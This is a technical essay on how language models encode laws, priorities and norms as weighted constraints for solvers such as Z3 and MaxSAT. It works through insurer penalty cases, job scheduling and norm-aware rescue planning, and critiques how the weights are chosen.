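Each case starts as the regulator's public summary of a penalty. A language model identifies the articles of law the summary cites, and a program fetches their text from a database of 75 laws with 3,753 provisions. A search step adds related provisions that the summary may not mention. The language model then writes the law as formulas and records the facts as values of variables.

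The worked example is the life insurer Mercuries Life. At the end of 2023, its capital ratio was 111.09% and its net worth ratio was 2.97% (Taipei Times, 2024). The capital ratio is the insurer's own capital divided by its risk capital, an amount that reflects the risks it carries. The legal minimum for the capital ratio is 200%, according to Chambers' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The law sorts insurers into four levels. Hsia and colleagues encode these levels and give each one a condition for avoiding a penalty.

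| Level | Capital ratio | No penalty if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% or more | always |
| 2 | 150% to under 200% | the insurer has submitted and executed an improvement plan |
| 3 | 50% to under 150% | the level 2 condition holds, and `person_removed` and `asset_approved` are true |
| 4 | under 50%, or negative net worth | `L4_exec` is true |

The recorded facts are an own capital of 111.09, a risk capital of 100, a net worth of 2.97, and a plan that was submitted but not executed. They don't include values for `person_removed` or `asset_approved`. Hsia and colleagues treat such variables as free, so the solver can choose their values.

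The solver then runs three times.

1. **Consistency check.** It receives only the law. If the formulas contradict each other, the language model has to revise them.
2. **Illegality check.** It receives the law, the facts and the statement "there is no penalty", all as hard constraints. The expected answer is "unsatisfiable", because the regulator did penalize the company. If the solver finds a solution, the encoding has missed the violation and the language model tries again.
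3. **Optimization.** The facts become soft constraints, normally with a weight of 1 each, and Z3 looks for a lawful solution that changes as few of them as possible.

Mercuries Life's ratio of 111.09% puts the insurer in level 3. It hasn't executed its plan, so it fails the level 3 condition and "there is no penalty" can't be true. The second check therefore correctly returns "unsatisfiable". The third run returns a single change, from "plan not executed" to "plan executed".

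### Other repairs at the same price

The printed formulas allow several repairs that cost no more than this one. The following analysis is not in the paper, and the code that Hsia and colleagues have published may contain constraints that the printed formulas leave out. Suppose that each fact has weight 1 and the solution must be free of penalties. Each of these changes is then enough by itself:

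| Changed fact | New value | Free variables the solver must set to true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan executed | true | `person_removed`, `asset_approved` | 1 |
| Own capital | 200 or more | none | 1 |
| Risk capital | above 0, at most 55.545 | none | 1 |
| Net worth | below 0 | `L4_exec` | 1 |

New capital and lower risk both move the insurer into level 1, where no penalty applies. The last repair, a negative net worth, drops the insurer into level 4. The paper never defines `L4_exec`, so the solver can set it to true and the penalty disappears. Under these formulas, Mercuries Life could comply with the law by becoming insolvent, which is absurd. Defining the level 4 measures properly could remove that row, but the other three would remain.

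Core-guided search shows why equal weights don't determine which row the solver returns. Each change resolves the conflict on its own, so any core must contain all four original facts. If a core left one out, changing that fact would resolve the conflict while every member of the core still held, so the core would not be contradictory. The solver finds this core, raises its lower bound from 0 to 1, and accepts whichever one-change repair it reaches first. "Execute the plan" is among the best answers, but a different constraint order or version of Z3 could produce another.

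The reported repair also depends on more than the one change. Level 3 requires `person_removed` and `asset_approved` as well, and the solver makes both true without penalty because no soft constraint requires them to be false. The system's list of changes for an auditor contains only the soft constraints that the solver broke, so an auditor who reads "execute the plan" would not learn that the solution also assumes a removal and an approval.

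Hsia and colleagues leave unmentioned variables free to avoid unwarranted assumptions. This works well in the illegality check, where "unsatisfiable" means that no values of the free variables make the case lawful, so the insurer is in breach whatever it did about the two unrecorded measures. But in the optimization, leaving the variables free introduces unwarranted assumptions, because the solver needs only one set of values that makes the case lawful and picks a favorable one. Engesser and Ciabattoni rejected this kind of best-case assumption for the car and the unseen cyclist.

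A programmer could instead assume that unmentioned measures have not happened, and add "person not removed" and "asset not approved" as soft constraints of weight 1. Executing the plan would then take three changes, while raising new capital would still take one, so the reported repair would lose instead of tying, although nothing about the insurer had changed. This assumption may be wrong too, since a short public summary can easily omit a measure the company took. It would probably be safer to leave the variables free, then test the repair by rerunning the solver with each of them set to false. If the penalty returns, the auditor can ask the company whether it took that measure.

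If the three financial figures were hard constraints, "execute the plan" would be the only one-change repair. There is a good case for treating them that way, because nobody can change a ratio from last December. But the insurer would then execute a plan to raise its capital and still have a ratio of 111.09%.

### What the regulator wanted

In July 2024, the Taipei Times reported, the regulator barred the insurer from deals with related parties and gave it a month to file more detailed measures. The plan from May included new shares, a property transfer and bonds. By then the capital ratio had recovered to 150%, but an official said the plan would add at most 30.4 percentage points even if everything went smoothly. That would bring the ratio to 180.4%, still short of 200%.

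So the repair the solver reported would not have satisfied the regulator. The printed formulas test whether the insurer has carried out its plan, but not whether the plan is good enough. With the insurer at 180.4% and its plan executed, they would place it in level 2 with its measures complete and no penalty. They also omit the 3% minimum for the net worth ratio, which the insurer had not met.

The full encoding may be better than the paper's example. Elsewhere, Hsia and colleagues list constraint names for the same penalty notice, including `req_net_worth`, `req_final_CAR` and `def_total_improvement`. The last two seem to refer to the capital adequacy ratio after the plan and the improvement the plan brings. If so, the published code connects the plan to the ratio, and the example is a simplification.

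Another difference is that Chambers describes the supervisory measures for each level as steps the regulator may take, such as restricting an insurer's investments or the pay of the people responsible for it, whereas the printed formulas require every measure at a given level before the penalty disappears. This replaces the regulator's discretion with a fixed checklist, which a solver can handle much more easily than an official's judgement about whether investors will really sign.

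陳于晴 reported for the Taiwanese news site cnyes in 2025 that the insurer's ratio was 136.3% at the end of 2024, still in level 3. The regulator barred it from new property investments, cut its chairman's pay by 30% and asked for another plan.

### Results on 87 cases

The language model encoded 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%) correctly at the first attempt. Each encoding took about 37 seconds to generate. Human reviewers compared each encoding with its case, and when they found a fault, Hsia and colleagues counted it as incorrect and had the model revise it. Typical faults were leaving out the affected clients, failing to set a fine to zero once the case was lawful, and writing constraints that contradicted each other. An average case had about 13 variables and 31 constraints, 37% of them soft. The largest had 63 constraints, which is small for a modern solver.

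The automatic checks are weaker evidence of correctness than the human review. All 87 cases ended in a penalty, so the illegality check tests only whether an encoding finds a violation. An encoding that penalized every company, whatever it did, would pass the consistency and illegality checks and fail only at the optimization stage, where no change of facts could remove the penalty. Including lawful companies in the test cases would have shown whether the encodings also recognize when no violation occurred.

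A second experiment compared lists of violations. Hsia and colleagues turned the soft constraints into hard ones, collected the cores that Z3 returned over several rounds, and took their union. This gave 5.08 violations per case, against 6.40 from the language model alone. They had no independent list of the true violations, so the shorter lists may not be more accurate. For Mercuries Life, the language model's list included the uncertainty of a planned private sale of securities. Hsia and colleagues consider this a financial risk wrongly listed as a violation. They may be right about the statute, but the regulator cited doubts about whether the insurer could raise the money among its reasons for acting.

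The third experiment asked for repairs, and the solver method scored 100% accuracy against 33.3% for the language model alone. The solver method was bound to score 100%, because Hsia and colleagues took the solver's own verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", as the correct answer for each case. The figure does not measure whether a lawyer would accept the repairs.

The verdicts were also predictable. Hsia and colleagues picked 24 cases at random and added contradictory constraints, such as requiring a ratio above 200% while setting own capital to zero. Those 24 were unsatisfiable and the other 63 were satisfiable. The solver can change as many soft facts as it needs to, so a case with consistent laws should be satisfiable.

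The language model gave a correct repair for 13 of the 63 satisfiable cases and identified 16 of the 24 unsatisfiable ones, for a total of 29 out of 87. A program that always answered "satisfiable" would have given the right verdict in 63 cases (72%), but the comparison is a little unfair because the model also had to produce a working repair. The model received the case text, the statutes and the soft variables with their values, but apparently not the hard constraints that determined whether its repair worked.

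The paper doesn't name the model, though an earlier workshop version, *A Hybrid Framework for Financial Regulatory Compliance* (2025), used OpenAI's API. This makes the 33.3% hard to apply to any particular system and poor evidence about late-2026 models.

Speed is a more solid advantage, but it depends on reusing the encoding. The solver found a repair in 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 1.47 seconds for the language model, but the solver's time excludes the 37 seconds it took to write the encoding. The language model alone is therefore faster for a single question, and the solver method catches up after about 25 questions about the same case. A company comparing different ways to raise capital might well ask that many.

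A related paper, *A Certifiable Agentic Framework for Tax Optimization via LLM-SMT Reasoning* (Hwang, 2026), also used a language model to write Z3 encodings, but compared their results with the Taiwanese finance ministry's online tax calculator and corrected the encodings until the two agreed. Most areas of financial regulation have no official calculator to provide an independent check. For penalty cases, the nearest equivalent might be the regulator's later decisions to accept or reject a company's actual remedy.

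### What a weight of 1 asserts

Equal weights are still a judgement about what matters. With a weight of 1 on every fact, raising own capital from 111.09 to 200, an increase of 80%, carries the same penalty as correcting one true-or-false entry. The size of the increase doesn't affect the penalty, because a soft constraint such as "own capital is 111.09" is either kept or broken. Raising own capital to 2 million would break it just as raising it to 200 does. A programmer who wants the smallest sufficient increase has to add a second objective that minimises the distance from the original figure.

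The penalty is the clearest example of how equal weights can go wrong. In the repair experiment, "the penalty is zero" was a soft constraint. If it had weight 1 like the facts, accepting the penalty and changing nothing would violate a total weight of 1, the same as every repair in the table above. Hsia and colleagues avoid this tie by giving the penalty constraint a higher weight. They don't state the value, but it has to exceed the smallest total weight that any repair violates. No case had more than 25 soft constraints, so with the other weights at 1, any value above 25 would be enough.

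They argue for counting changes because the smallest set of corrections fits a legal principle of minimal intervention. In administrative law, however, that principle usually concerns how heavy a burden an authority places on someone, and the number of changes measures that poorly. Correcting three dates on a form counts as three changes, while removing a director counts as only one. The count also depends on how the language model divided the facts into variables. It seems a reasonable measure of burden only when the changes are similarly difficult, for example when a company has left out several routine disclosures and has to decide which to make.

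Some facts should be hard constraints. One sample explanation in the paper reads "The company failed to submit a remediation plan within the statutory period." The solver can flip that fact at a penalty of 1, but the company can no longer meet the deadline. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this problem by letting the solver vary only what the agent can decide. Hwang sets a similar limit for tax planning. After finding the best solution, the system tests whether changing entries that the official form sets to zero by default would improve the result. It doesn't change the user's constraints or nonzero figures.

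The same division would help with the penalty cases. If the encoding made past events hard and kept only the company's remaining options soft, a weight of 1 would at least compare actions the company could still take. Ties would remain, but a solver such as RC2 can list all the minimum-weight repairs, and the compliance officer could choose among them. For Mercuries Life, the officer would see "execute the plan" next to "raise own capital to 200" and would know to ask whether the plan raises enough capital.

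## Weights written by a language model: priorities stated in plain words

Equal weights don't suit most people, because they care more about some constraints than others and say so in words such as "important" or "if possible". Orvalho and colleagues have a language model read such instructions and write a Python program that encodes the task as weighted partial MaxSAT. The program calls the RC2 solver, whose solution is the plan.

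Their tasks involve preferences rather than norms. They cover scheduling, set cover (choosing sets that together contain every required element at the lowest cost), and maximum independent set (picking as many points of a network as possible, with no two of them linked). The encoding also works for norms, since "start job 4 by time 3, medium priority" becomes a weighted soft clause just as "send the record by 18:00" did. The user's authority over the weights carries over less easily, because a user can decide how much a late job matters to them, but the hospital's redaction norm protects a patient who never sees the instructions.

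### Six jobs on one machine

In the paper's main example, a machine has to run six jobs in time slots 0 to 7, one job per slot.

| Job | Must run after | Preferred latest slot | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| J0 | J5 | 4 | high |
| J1 | J2 and J3 | 0 | high |
| J2 | – | 5 | high |
| J3 | – | 2 | medium |
| J4 | J5 | 3 | medium |
| J5 | – | 3 | medium |

The order of the jobs is a hard constraint and the deadlines are soft. When Orvalho and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a schedule without a solver, it put J1 in slot 2 and J2 in slot 5, although J2 has to come before J1. When the same model wrote MaxSAT code, the RC2 solver returned J3, J5, J4, J0, J2, J1 in slots 1 to 6, which misses only J1's deadline.

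This is a good example of why a solver helps, but the priorities don't affect the result. Two jobs must run before J1, so it can't start at 0 and every schedule misses that deadline. Some schedules miss no other deadline. {J1} is therefore the only minimal violation set, and any positive weights produce it, even if "medium" gets a larger number than "high".

The printed schedule also breaks the instruction to choose the lexicographically earliest schedule among those with the same penalty. If every job moved one slot earlier, the schedule would satisfy the same constraints and miss the same deadline. This error wouldn't affect the paper's evaluation, which checks only the hard constraints and the total penalty.

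### How many mediums make a high

The priorities start to matter if we invent two changes, moving J1's deadline from 0 to 2 and J5's from 3 to 2. J1 can now be on time, but only if J2, J3 and J1 fill the first three slots, which makes J5 and J4 late. The minimal violation sets are {J1} and {J4, J5}, so the solver has to compare missing one high-priority deadline with missing two medium-priority ones.

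| High | Medium | Penalty for missing J1 | Penalty for missing J4 and J5 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | J1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | either set |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | J4 and J5 |

All three rows are reasonable readings of "high" and "medium". The solver protects J1 only if the number for "high" is more than twice the number for "medium", and the words don't specify a ratio.

Orvalho and colleagues don't say who chooses the weights for the two priorities. Neither their text nor the prompts in their appendix give numbers for them. One prompt asks the model to plan the soft constraints and the "Objective (weighted MaxSAT)", but the only weights in the prompts are in sample code for calling RC2, where a soft clause has weight 3. The numbers may be in the task descriptions that the models received, which the paper doesn't print. If so, the experiment tests whether a model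 can copy a weight into the right clause; otherwise, each model had to invent its weights and was marked against weights it had never seen.

*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for problems with soft constraints, makes choosing the weights part of the task. In its nurse-rostering problem, each method has to infer penalty weights from a plain-language description and is then scored using the published weights of 1, 2, 3 or 100. A second version gives the methods these weights in advance, so comparing the two shows how much of the error comes from inferring them. Orvalho and colleagues' results can't be broken down this way.

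### Three errors behind one kind of proof

A language model that writes the whole encoding can get a hard constraint, a soft constraint or a weight wrong. Suppose the correct weights for the user's priorities in the changed schedule are 3 for "high" and 2 for "medium". The next table shows what the solver could return after one mistake of each kind.

| Encoding | Jobs in slots 0 to 5 | Penalty reported | Penalty under the correct encoding |
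|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | J5, J3, J4, J0, J2, J1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard constraint "J2 before J1" missing | J5, J3, J1, J4, J0, J2 | 0 | none, because the schedule is impossible |
| J5's deadline entered as 3 instead of 2 | J2, J3, J1, J5, J0, J4 | 2 | 4 |
| "Medium" entered as 1 instead of 2 | J2, J3, J1, J5, J0, J4 | 2 | 4 |

RC2's proof of optimality is valid in every row because it covers only the clauses the solver received. All three wrong encodings even yield a lower penalty than the correct one.

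Some of these errors are easier to find than others. Anyone who knows that J1 needs J2's output will see that the second schedule can't work. The wrong deadline is harder to notice, but the user could find it by comparing the finished schedule with the original deadlines. The wrong weight produces the same schedule as the wrong deadline, but a list of the missed deadlines would be accurate. To find this error, the user would have to object to the choice itself, or read the weights and know what they should be.

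*OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for finding mistakes in optimization models written by language models, lists wrong weights as a separate class of error. One cause is a difference in units. If an objective adds a cost in money to emissions in tons, each with a weight of 1, the term with the larger numbers can decide the result by itself.

### How often the encodings were right

Orvalho and colleagues tested 25 problem instances in each family. Each instance came in four versions, one without user preferences and three with different preferences (p1, p2 and p3), making 300 tasks in total. The language model wrote the code either straight away or after drafting a plan of the variables, constraints and objective. They accepted an answer if it satisfied the hard constraints of a hidden reference encoding and had the lowest possible penalty under that encoding's weights.

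If the code failed, the model could revise it for up to five rounds. The paper is inconsistent about what counted as failure. The main text says the models received only error messages about crashes and wrong formats, while the appendix says a non-optimal answer also led to a revision. If the appendix is right, the models had help that a real user, who has no reference encoding, couldn't give them.

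The table shows the percentage of accepted answers over all four versions. The first column of results is for ordinary Python code that doesn't call a solver.

| Family and model | Python without a solver | MaxSAT | MaxSAT after a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 36 | 56 |
| Independent set: GPT-5.5 | 13 | 32 | 51 |
| Independent set: Llama 3.3 | 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Independent set: Qwen3-Coder | 6 | 15 | 20 |
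| Scheduling: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 44 | 59 |
| Scheduling: GPT-5.5 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Scheduling: Llama 3.3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Scheduling: Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Set cover: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 79 | 87 |
| Set cover: GPT-5.5 | 45 | 76 | 82 |
| Set cover: Llama 3.3 | 41 | 62 | 45 |
| Set cover: Qwen3-Coder | 25 | 49 | 29 |

Two other baselines did worse in most cases. Models that answered directly got no independent-set or scheduling tasks right, and those that reasoned step by step got at most 4% right. On set cover, models got 14% to 34% of tasks right with direct answers and 27% to 37% with step-by-step reasoning. Calling a solver clearly helps. Drafting a plan first helped the two stronger models but often hurt the other two.

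These averages include the version without preferences, which was usually the easiest. For the two stronger models, with a plan, the rates divide as follows:

| Family and model | No preferences | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| Independent set: GPT-5.5 | 96 | 72 | 28 | 8 |
| Scheduling: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 56 | 48 | 36 |
| Scheduling: GPT-5.5 | 92 | 92 | 20 | 20 |
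| Set cover: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 88 | 80 | 80 |
| Set cover: GPT-5.5 | 100 | 88 | 72 | 68 |

Without the first column, GPT-5.5's average on scheduling falls from 56% to 44%, and Gemini's on independent set from 56% to 41%.

Most of the failures on the versions with preferences probably come from errors in the soft constraints or the weights. The four versions of an instance presumably share their hard constraints, and both models nearly always encoded those well enough to solve the version without preferences. It's hard to locate the errors more precisely, because Orvalho and colleagues don't report how many rejected answers were infeasible and how many were suboptimal, or how p1, p2 and p3 differ. Even so, the result is discouraging for an agent with norms, because the soft constraints would encode its norms.

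In another experiment, Orvalho and colleagues gave each model plans written by the other models. This comes close to changing who writes the weights, because preferences first become weighted clauses in the plan. On the p2 scheduling tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20% of cases with its own plans, 8% with Gemini's, 4% with Llama's and 24% with Qwen's. Each figure is based on 25 tasks, so the difference between 20% and 24% is a single task.

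Language models also make mistakes with less standard hard constraints. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, took a set of classic planning problems and added one sentence to each. A typical one is "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after", which is closer to a conditional norm than a deadline is. The models either planned directly or wrote a formal version of the problem, in some cases as Python code for Z3. The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, lost about 30%. These problems had no weights, so every failure came from the rules or the planning.

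By contrast, Hsia and colleagues' model encoded 86% of the Taiwanese penalty cases correctly on the first attempt. The difference may come from the tasks, since human reviewers judged those encodings and every case had the same outcome. Newer models than those studied may also do better, but they would still need a way to determine what "high" means as a priority.

### Users who mark rules as hard or soft

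One way to avoid inventing numbers is to ask users only whether each rule is hard or soft. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that takes this approach, with users typing their rules in ordinary language. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly the system should enforce each rule, but users struggled to choose a value and understand its effect.

In U-Define, which doesn't use MaxSAT, a language model drafts three plans. The system translates the hard rules and the plans into a formal language, and a model checker, a program that tests a plan against logical rules, lists the violations. A second language model rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft rules. The system then ranks the plans by the number of hard rules they break. In effect, this gives every hard rule a weight of 1 and uses the soft rules only as information for the user.

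Twelve everyday users each planned a vacation, a wedding or a dinner under four conditions: hard and soft rules (the full system), soft rules only, hard rules only, and neither. They rated the full system as more useful than the version with neither (p = 0.0003) and the version with only hard rules (p = 0.0074). They did not rate it significantly differently from the soft-only version, but they needed fewer rounds of corrections with it (p = 0.0176). Six professional planners then tried the full system on their own tasks. They relied mostly on hard rules, for budgets, deadlines and regulations, and often left the soft ones blank.

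The study supports letting people separate requirements from wishes, but it doesn't show that two categories work better than numbers, because none of the four conditions had a slider. With two categories, users also can't say that one wish matters more than another. Five of the everyday users got around this by making a soft rule hard when a plan ignored it. That works in U-Define, which shows the user a plan even if it breaks hard rules. In MaxSAT, users who made too many rules hard could end up with no plan.

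The translation of hard rules was also less reliable than the 83.12% accuracy that Lee and colleagues report on 36 rules suggests. That figure measures how similar the text of each formula was to a human version, not how many formulas were correct. For example, the rule "at least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" became "a snack is given at some point", which has similar text but a different meaning. The system translates each formula back into ordinary language so that the user can reject it, which seems a better safeguard than the score suggests. However, a weight of 3 has no equally obvious translation back into words.

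### A checker that doesn't need weights

Some systems avoid weights by refusing any action that breaks a rule. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a checker for agents that call software tools, such as one that cancels a flight. Before each call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and Z3 tests whether the call is consistent with those facts and the company's policy. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the system blocks the call and shows the agent the unsatisfiable core. The agent can try again up to three times before it hands control back to the user.

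The checker doesn't need a penalty for each breach because the agent can always decline to make the call. This is enough for a policy made up only of prohibitions, since an agent that does nothing keeps all of them. It isn't enough when doing nothing is also a breach. In the case of the patient's record, a checker that enforced redaction would block the unredacted file at 17:00 without weighing redaction against the other two norms, and the assistant would miss both the 18:00 deadline and the doctor's sign-off.

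Winston and colleagues tested the checker on 50 airline customer-service tasks with a 1,242-word policy. With the checker, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer of the correct calls. Overall success was slightly higher, and more consistent when the agent repeated the same task.

People had to help write the formal policy. A commercial tool produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover roughly 95% of the rules, but many of its formal rules were too loose. One formula allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid it after that, so Z3 accepted later cancellations. Z3 treats an action as compliant whenever the formulas leave the question open, as it did with the free variables in the Taiwanese cases.

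*PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing agents of this kind, assigns each policy a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. But it examines calls the agent has already made, so it uses the severities to grade past breaches and doesn't help the agent choose which policy to breach.

### Would a model give the same weights twice?

As of early October 2026, no 2026 study appears to have asked language models to assign numerical weights to a set of norms and measured how consistent the numbers are. Several studies test whether a model's choices between values are stable enough for weights to describe them, which is a weaker property.

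*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices between seven moral principles, such as respecting people's freedom, fit any ranking. The models chose between the principles in all 21 possible pairs, in scenarios about harm to civilians in a military operation. Some models' choices fit no ranking. This matters for MaxSAT because its weights are numbers, which can always be put in order. If a model puts privacy above punctuality, punctuality above a signature and a signature above privacy, no three weights can reproduce its choices. A model asked for weights directly would still produce three numbers, and a reader couldn't detect the cycle from them.

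Wording affects the choices too. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models had to choose between pairs of values in dilemmas that came in five variants. Each model made the same choice in all five variants for between 57% and 69% of the dilemmas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the format of the question mattered more than its wording. Four older models judged everyday moral conflicts under three formats, and only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three. Asking a model for weights is another format, and the results may well differ from all of these.

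A possible remedy is to ask only for comparisons and calculate the weights from them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does this for the criteria in a grading rubric, partly because earlier research found that models' numerical ratings are inconsistent. For every pair of criteria, a model picks the more important one. Each answer goes into a table as a fixed ratio α, meaning the more important criterion counts α times as much as the other. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector. For three criteria, this is the same as multiplying the entries in each row and taking the cube root of each product.

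Applying this to the patient's record, which is a calculation not in the paper, shows that the problem of the numbers remains. Suppose the model puts redaction above punctuality and both above sign-off. The three weights are then

$$\alpha^{2/3}, \quad 1, \quad \alpha^{-2/3}.$$

With α = 2, the weights are about 1.59, 1 and 0.63. Redaction (1.59) weighs less than the other two norms together (1.63), so the solver breaks it. With α = 3, the weights are about 2.08, 1 and 0.48, so the solver keeps redaction and breaks the other two. The plan changes when α is about 2.06. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the programmer chooses the plan by setting α.

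A person who can't say how many medium priorities equal a high one may still know which of two plans is better. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses a language model to turn a user's wishes into the parameters of an optimization problem, then shows the user the solutions and collects feedback. For the changed schedule, the user would see one plan with J1 late and another with J4 and J5 late, and could choose between them without giving either priority a number.

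## Weights taken from penalties: planning with fines

Authorities fine people who break some norms, and a designer could use these fines as weights instead of having a programmer or language model choose them. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that could use such numbers. Each norm has a penalty, each goal has a value, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total value after subtracting penalties. It uses answer set programming, but its objective translates directly to MaxSAT.

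### Goals, timed actions and norms

In the main example, an agent plans a rescue team's work after an earthquake. The values and penalties are illustrative. Every action takes a fixed time, and its conditions must hold until it ends. Actions can overlap if they don't interfere, but no two can start at the same time.

| Action | Duration | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect shock | 1 | none | shock on record |
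| Evacuate | 5 | shock on record, people in the area | area empty |
| Secure | 3 | area empty | area secure |
| Build shelter | 4 | area empty and secure | shelter ready |
| Get medicine | 3 | earthquake on record, people wounded | medicine available |
| Detect poison | 1 | none | poison on record |
| Stop water | 1 | poison on record, water running | water off |

The table follows the printed program. The formal description also requires that no shock be on record for building the shelter. That would make the shelter impossible to build, because evacuation needs a recorded shock and no action clears the record.

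There are two goals. A hospital has a value of 25 and needs medics, water and medicine. A survivors' camp has a value of 18 and needs a secure area and a shelter. A plan reaches a goal if all of that goal's requirements hold at the same time at least once. Every plan must reach at least one goal.

A norm has five parts: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a deadline counted from the end of the trigger, and a penalty. The example has two:

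- **n₁:** after detecting a shock, do not start building a shelter for 3 time units (penalty 5).
- **n₂:** after detecting poison, stop the water within 2 time units (penalty 10).

Each trigger creates a new instance of the norm with its own deadline. If the agent detects a shock at time 3, the detection ends at 4 and the prohibition lasts until 7. The utility of a plan π is the value of the goals it reaches minus the penalties for the instances it violates:

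$$U(\pi) = \sum_{g \text{ reached}} v(g) \; - \sum_{n \text{ violated}} c(n)$$

Shams and colleagues compare three plans.

| Plan | Goals reached | Instances violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital and camp | n₁ twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses plan 3, which breaks no norm. If plan 3 weren't available, it would choose plan 2 over plan 1, because the camp is worth more than the two penalties.

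The printed program also shows why plan 2 breaks the prohibition, though the paper doesn't give this reasoning. The camp takes 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 13 time units, which is all the program allows, so building must start at time 9. By then the prohibition from the first detection, at time 0, has ended. The agent can violate n₁ twice only by detecting shocks again at times 7 and 8. Plan 3 avoids the penalties because the agent doesn't check for shocks just before it builds.

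This is a serious weakness in the example, because the planner decides whether to include the action of detecting a shock, which always succeeds. The water norm has the same problem, since an agent that never tests the water never has to stop it. Shams and colleagues suggest extending their norms to cover states as well as actions, which would let the poison itself trigger the duty. The designer would still have to deal with an agent that doesn't know about the poison, perhaps by making the test an obligation too.

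### One soft clause for each instance

In MaxSAT, "hospital" becomes a soft clause of weight 25 and "camp" one of weight 18, with a hard clause requiring at least one of them. For n₁, the programmer creates a violation variable v_s for every time s at which the agent could detect a shock. Hard constraints link it to the actions:

$$\text{detect}_s \land \text{build}_u \rightarrow v_s, \qquad u = s+1,\; s+2,\; s+3 .$$

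Each "not v_s" is then a soft clause of weight 5. For n₂, a hard constraint makes an instance's violation variable true if the agent detects poison at s and doesn't stop the water at s+1 or s+2. The corresponding soft clause has weight 10. Plans 1, 2 and 3 now have costs of 18, 10 and 0. Each cost is 43 minus the plan's utility, so plan 3 is again the best.

In plan 2, the team builds one shelter and the agent pays two penalties, because two detections have each created a prohibition. Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, describe an earlier version from 2015 that deducts each norm's penalty at most once. A third method would count forbidden acts. The three methods can give different totals:

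| Events | Once per norm | Once per instance | Once per forbidden act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detections, then one shelter | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| One detection, then two shelters | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the camp were worth 8 and plan 3 weren't available, the agent would build the shelter when the penalty was 5 but not when it was 10. A designer who takes a penalty from a statute should therefore also take the statute's unit. For example, a driver who passes two warning signs and then parks illegally would normally expect one fine.

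The 2017 program has a related flaw. It adds up the penalties in pairs of penalty and trigger time, and answer set programming counts identical pairs only once. If one action triggered two different norms with the same penalty and the agent broke both, the program would count only one penalty. Goals of equal value have the same problem. It doesn't arise in the example, where all the numbers differ, or in MaxSAT, which counts every soft clause separately.

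### When a goal pays for a violation

Engesser and Ciabattoni count only violations in their objective, whereas Shams and colleagues put goals and norms in one sum, so the value of a goal can determine whether the agent keeps a norm. In an example from their 2015 paper, an employee wants to earn a certificate, submit some marking and go on strike. The employee can use company money to pay for the certificate's test, but must then attend a company meeting or incur a penalty of 4. Strikers can't attend meetings, and they can't do the marking because it has to be done in the office.

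| Value of certificate, submission, strike | Certificate and strike, norm broken | Certificate and submission, norm kept |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 9 | 8 + 9 − 4 = **13** | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 5, 7, 7 | 5 + 7 − 4 = 8 | 5 + 7 = **12** |

The norm and its penalty are the same in both rows. The employee breaks the norm in the first row only because the strike is worth much more than the marking. A penalty above 6 would have changed that choice.

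A plan that breaks norms beats one that keeps them whenever the extra value of its goals exceeds the extra penalties. A valuable enough goal can therefore outweigh the penalty for any violation that a hard constraint doesn't rule out. Shams and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an agent may do better to break a norm that hinders an important goal. That seems right for an agent that breaks a parking rule during a rescue.

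The approach looks much worse in the case of the poisoned water. Suppose the agent has detected poison and, unlike in the original model, the hospital needs water the whole time. Stopping the water would lose a goal worth 25, while leaving it on carries a penalty of 10. The agent would keep supplying poisoned water to the hospital, because the goal requires only that water be available.

The designer could make the water norm a hard constraint, which researchers on norms call regimentation. Setting the penalty for this violation above 43, the combined value of both goals, would also ensure that the goals could not outweigh it. But the designer would then be choosing the penalty to rule out the violation instead of taking it from a schedule of fines.

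*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) takes the stricter approach. Its agent carries out a plan only if it can prove that the plan is permissible, so no goal can justify a violation. Like Winston and colleagues' checker, this approach doesn't help when doing nothing is a breach, because an obligation only makes an action permissible and gives the agent no reason to propose it.

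### Penalties when the goal is fixed

More recent work in answer set programming leaves the goal out of the penalty total. In *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (2023), the agent picks the plan with the lowest total penalty unless it has an emergency goal, such as saving a life. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, compare the penalties of plans that reach a given goal. The goal then needs no assigned value, but if only forbidden plans can reach it, an agent that is allowed to break norms will break them however large the penalty.

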